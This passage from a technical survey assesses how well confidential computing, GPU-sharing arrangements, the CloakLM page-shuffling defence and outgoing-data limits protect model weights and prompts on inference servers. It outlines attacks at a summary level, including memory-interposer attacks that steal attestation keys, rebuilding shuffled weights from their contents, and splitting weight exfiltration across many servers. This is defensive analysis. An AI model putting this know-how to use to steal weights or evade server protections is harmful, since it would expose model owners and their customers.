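| Four GPUs, answers of 2,048 tokens | 1.5% |
| Eight GPUs, answers of 2,048 tokens | About 3% |
| Eight GPUs, answers of 256 tokens | 14.4% |
| Training on eight GPUs | 10–13% |

The first two rows come from different models, so they are not an exact before-and-after comparison. The large loss came from the way SGLang schedules its work. It normally reads back one token while the GPU computes the next, but confidential mode makes it wait for each token. With 64 requests at once, this reduced GPU utilization from 74% to 57%. The modified version restores the overlap by using a separate worker to read back the tokens.

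Launching kernels also takes longer, because the host has to encrypt its commands. In confidential mode, each launch took 15.7 microseconds instead of 3.45. In a small test program, one step of text generation needed 181 launches and took 6.4 milliseconds instead of 2.6. With all the launches recorded as one CUDA graph, which the host can start with a single command, the step took 2.59 milliseconds instead of 2.50. Asad and Grunseid estimate the time that confidential mode adds by multiplying the number of launches by 12 microseconds. For 181 launches, this gives 2.2 milliseconds, well below the 3.7 they measured, so their formula is better treated as a minimum.

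Encrypting NVLink traffic between GPUs reduces its bandwidth by about 10–18%. The effect on users depends on how much the GPUs communicate. They exchange a lot of data while processing a prompt, so the slowdown takes up a larger share of the total time when the answer is short. Loading weights from the host was about 15 times slower in one test, at 3.5 GB/s instead of 51.6 GB/s. At that speed, the 14 GB example model takes 4 seconds to load instead of 0.3, but this happens only when the server starts.

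NVIDIA claims that inference in confidential mode reaches up to 98% of normal speed. Asad and Grunseid's measurements support this for a well-configured server, but switching the mode on without further configuration could reduce speed by a third. They published their unfavourable results too, but they work for a company called Confidential.ai, so independent tests would be useful. Jain and colleagues cite earlier studies that found 10–20% longer response times.

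Adoption is hard to judge, possibly because of the cost. In a survey reported by VentureBeat, 75% of organizations said they were adopting confidential computing, but Jain and colleagues state that most inference still runs without it. Both could be true, since "adopting" may include trials.

### The guarantee against each attacker

Confidential computing offers almost no protection against a remote client. A program inside the virtual machine reads its memory in plaintext, so the Ollama over-read would still work, and the server would send out the stolen prompts. Guesses against a shared KV cache would also still work, unless each customer has a separate cache.

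The protection against co-tenants is much stronger. Another virtual machine on the same host cannot read the protected main memory or the protected region of the GPU. In confidential mode, NVIDIA assigns whole GPUs to a single virtual machine, so no other customer can run kernels on the victim's GPU. This prevents GPUBreach and the attacks on leftover registers and local memory, unless the customer lets several people run programs inside the same virtual machine.

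An operator can no longer read the model's memory directly, but can still observe the hardware around it. Gu and colleagues simulated such an operator by reading the H100's 16 MB of control-register space in 4-byte steps. In confidential mode, 99.78% of about 4.2 million reads returned zero, but 1,042 returned other values. NVIDIA has not published what most of these registers do.

The same researchers intercepted the driver's commands to the GPU's control processor. The contents were encrypted, but information about the order and status of the commands was not. An operator could use that information to follow the activity, and might be able to repeat, reorder or drop commands by changing it. Transfers of 4,096 bytes also took noticeably longer than small ones, so timing could reveal something about a transfer's size. None of this exposed weights or prompts. However, a model server would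 normally send those by the route that CUDA programs use for their own data, which the researchers could not assess because NVIDIA keeps the software for it closed.

A GPU's power use still depends on its workload in confidential mode. In Asad and Grunseid's tests, one B200 drew 545 watts while handling 16 requests at once and 712 watts with 64. NVIDIA restricts the GPU's remote-management readings in this mode, but an operator can put a meter on the power cable. Confidential mode also disables the performance counters and CUDA's usual timing function. Asad and Grunseid describe the missing timing function as a deliberate defence against timing attacks, although NVIDIA says in its release notes that it may return. The researchers could still measure time with the GPU's own clock, so disabling the function does not prevent timing attacks from inside the virtual machine.

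The operator can also attack the CPU's protection. Gu and colleagues cite published flaws in both SEV-SNP and TDX. They warn that breaking into the confidential virtual machine effectively breaks the GPU's protection too, because that machine controls the GPU.

Encryption blocks the easiest attack for someone with physical access, which is recording the PCIe traffic. It does not remove the electromagnetic signals that BarraCUDA and Kraken measured, because the chip still calculates with decrypted weights. Hiding those signals would require measures such as masking. The server's main memory is another weak point.

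### Attacks on encrypted server memory

In autumn 2025, two academic groups published three physical attacks on the memory encryption that confidential virtual machines and SGX rely on. In each, the attacker fits an interposer, a small circuit board, between a memory module and its socket. A dishonest technician or the machine's owner can do this, but a customer who rents the machine over the internet cannot.

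*Battering RAM* used an interposer that cost about $50 to attack servers with DDR4 memory. The interposer behaves normally while the computer starts and checks its memory, then redirects some addresses to others. On the SGX servers tested, all protected programs share one encryption key, so an attacker can use their own protected program to make the processor decrypt the victim's data. With SEV-SNP, each virtual machine has its own key, but the attacker can restore old encrypted data and undermine attestation.

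*WireTap* and *TEE.fail*, both led by researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University, record the memory traffic. The encryption in these servers always turns the same data at the same address into the same ciphertext, so an attacker who recognizes repeated values during a known calculation can work out the calculation's secret key. *WireTap* recovered the key an SGX server uses to sign its attestation reports. *TEE.fail* extended the method to DDR5 memory and to newer servers with TDX and SEV-SNP, using equipment costing less than $1,000.

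A stolen attestation key is more dangerous than a few stolen prompts, because the attacker can use it to sign a false report for an unprotected computer. The customer's check then succeeds, so the customer sends the model to a machine that the attacker can read freely. *TEE.fail* reports that this also undermines NVIDIA's confidential GPUs, since customers rely on the CPU's report to confirm that a genuine confidential virtual machine controls the GPU. The attacker may need to open only one server, perhaps one bought for the purpose. A customer can reduce this risk by accepting reports only from machines that a trusted provider lists as its own.

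Intel and AMD replied that they do not promise their products will prevent physical attacks of this kind. NVIDIA's white paper, published a few weeks before the first of these attacks, also excludes "sophisticated physical attacks", but one of its stated goals is to ensure that interposers on PCIe and DDR memory cannot leak data or code. NVIDIA depends on the CPU makers' encryption to protect DDR memory, and the CPU makers do not promise that it will withstand such attacks. Customers should therefore treat confidential computing as protection against an operator who works through software, and rely on locked rooms and vetted staff to prevent physical attacks.

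### Ways to share a GPU

A provider that does not use confidential computing can still choose how closely its customers share hardware.

| Arrangement | What each customer gets | What remains shared |
|---|---|---|
| Time slicing | Turns on the GPU and a separate address space | Compute units, registers, local memory and caches in turn; memory chips and driver throughout |
| Simultaneous sharing (MPS) | A separate address space on Volta and later cards | Caches, memory chips, memory bandwidth and driver, all at the same time |
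| Hardware partitions (MIG) | Separate compute units, second-level cache and part of global memory | Driver, connection to the host, power and temperature sensors |
| One customer per GPU | The whole GPU while renting it | Host, connections to other GPUs, and the card itself from one customer to the next |

Time slicing keeps customers from using the compute units at the same time. However, it relies on memory clearing to prevent leaks of leftover data, and one customer can still time another's turns. According to Wang and Oswald, NVIDIA's vGPU, which divides a GPU among virtual machines, gives each one its own address space and execution context. Separate address spaces do not remove the timing differences.

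Simultaneous sharing makes better use of a GPU when no single program can keep it busy. The *GPUBreach* paper describes providers using MPS to run different users' containers on one card. One user can then measure competition for caches and memory bandwidth while another's program is running. NVIDIA did not support MPS in confidential mode as of August 2025. MPS seems best suited to programs that belong to the same company.

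MIG removes most of these shared parts, although the attack on the GH200 by Nazaraliyev and colleagues got around it through the shared driver. MIG is clearly the best option for a provider that has to share GPUs between strangers.

Giving each customer a whole GPU prevents other customers from running a kernel beside the victim's or hammering the same memory chips, but it costs more. If ten customers each need 20 GB of GPU memory, they would need three 80 GB cards if they shared and ten if they didn't. Renting out the whole server would also rule out attacks between connected GPUs, such as the one on the DGX-1. None of these arrangements protects a customer from the provider.

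### CloakLM

CloakLM, which Jain and colleagues published in June 2026, is meant to make a copy of the GPU's memory useless to an attacker who obtains one. Serving software usually stores each tensor in one continuous stretch of memory and loads the layers in order, so an attacker with a raw copy can find where each matrix begins and ends.

CloakLM disrupts attempts to copy a model's weights by loading the layers in random order and scattering the 2 MB pages that hold the weights across the GPU's physical memory. The page table keeps the pages in the right order for the model. CloakLM also sends meaningless traffic over the PCIe connection to slow down anyone copying data that way. The model's calculations stay the same, and operators need no new hardware.

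The researchers tried to rebuild a model from a memory copy made with TunnelS, an earlier attack in which a computer that takes no part in serving the model reads the GPU's memory through a modified driver. They grouped neighbouring pages and tried different orders until the model gave a known correct answer. They rebuilt 16 layers (11 GB) of a Llama model in about eight hours without CloakLM, but could not rebuild even 64 MB in that time with it, because the 32 pages that make up 64 MB have about 2.6 × 10³⁵ possible orders.

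The test of the Hermes attack used simulated traffic instead of traffic recorded with an analyzer. Shuffling the layers reduced the accuracy of a stolen two-class image classifier from about 0.9 to 0.5, which is no better than guessing.

The overhead is small. Shuffling the pages took 1.5 to 3 seconds and did not measurably delay later answers, and repeating it every 1,000 to 1,500 steps also had little effect. The extra PCIe traffic added 9.1 seconds to loading for a model with 8 billion weights and 35.5 seconds for one with 30 billion. The paper gives the rate as 1.1 seconds per GB, but its figures fit 1.1 seconds per billion weights. The defence increased the time needed to copy 48 GB from 45 seconds to over 8 minutes, which is unlikely to deter a thief. All the tests used L40S cards, whose memory is GDDR6, although the paper calls it HBM.

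CloakLM assumes that the attacker cannot learn how the pages fit together. Jain and colleagues exclude attackers who control the host's operating system or can read the page table. This assumption looks fragile, because a complete copy of an NVIDIA GPU's memory would normally include the page table. An attacker who could interpret it would recover every tensor intact and only have to work out which layer was which.

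The attacker could also work out the order of the pages from their contents, which is a much stronger attack than trying random orders. Each page holds about a million 2-byte weights, or 256 complete rows of a matrix with 4,096 columns. If the victim had fine-tuned a public model, the attacker could compare each page with the public weights to find its place. A 14 GB model has only about 7,000 pages, so even comparing every page with every position would take about 49 million comparisons, which an ordinary computer can handle.

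The simulated Hermes attack was also weaker than the original. In the original, Zhu and colleagues followed the commands that gave each kernel the location of its weights, and shuffling does not change that link. Jain and colleagues argue that modern servers largely hide such commands by replaying CUDA graphs. The host presumably still has to send the recorded sequence to the GPU once, so this argument needs testing on real traffic.

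Jain and colleagues describe their goal as "cost imposition, not secrecy", and would consider CloakLM successful if rebuilding a model took more effort than training a new one. An eight-hour test cannot establish that rebuilding is so difficult. CloakLM's overhead is low enough to use it as an extra obstacle, particularly where confidential computing is unavailable. However, it rearranges only the weights, so prompts, answers and access keys remain as readable in a memory copy as before.

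### Limits on outgoing data

An intruder who has gained control of a model server still has to move the weights somewhere else. On a connection of 10 gigabits per second, the 14 GB example model would take about 11 seconds to send. If a firewall lets the server send only 1 MB a second, it would take

14,000 MB / 1 MB per second = 14,000 seconds ≈ 3.9 hours

The limit can be this low because a chatbot's answers are small. In one of Asad and Grunseid's tests, eight B200s without confidential mode produced about 6,000 tokens a second for 128 users. At 5 bytes per token, that is about 30 KB of text a second. Real services send more because they wrap each piece of text in other data, but even several times that amount would fit under 1 MB a second. By comparison, the model's 229 billion weights take up about 114 GB at 4 bits each.

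| Limit on outgoing data | 14 GB of weights | 114 GB of weights | A 3 KB prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 gigabits per second | 11 seconds | 1.5 minutes | Under 0.01 milliseconds |
| 1 MB per second | 3.9 hours | 32 hours | 3 milliseconds |
| 100 KB per second | 39 hours | 13 days | 30 milliseconds |

A large model's size helps its owner here. The last column shows why the same limit does not protect prompts and access keys.

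The delay helps only if someone notices the transfer and stops it. A thief could also cut the 3.9 hours to about 58 minutes by quantizing the weights from 16 bits to 4 before sending them. If 100 servers hold copies of the same model and each may send 1 MB a second, an intruder who controls them all could send a different part from each and finish in 140 seconds. The operator should therefore limit the total for all servers that hold the model, and raise an alarm when the amount sent over a day is unusually large.

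Restricting the addresses a model server can contact also helps. The server may need only a few known addresses, and a list of permitted ones would have blocked the upload in the Ollama attack. It would not stop data from leaking in an ordinary reply to a customer.

The operator has to enforce both measures on separate equipment, because an intruder with administrator rights could switch off a firewall on the server itself. Separate equipment still cannot detect the covert channel through leftover registers. An intruder could use that channel to send the weights to an accomplice on the same GPU whose connection has no limit.
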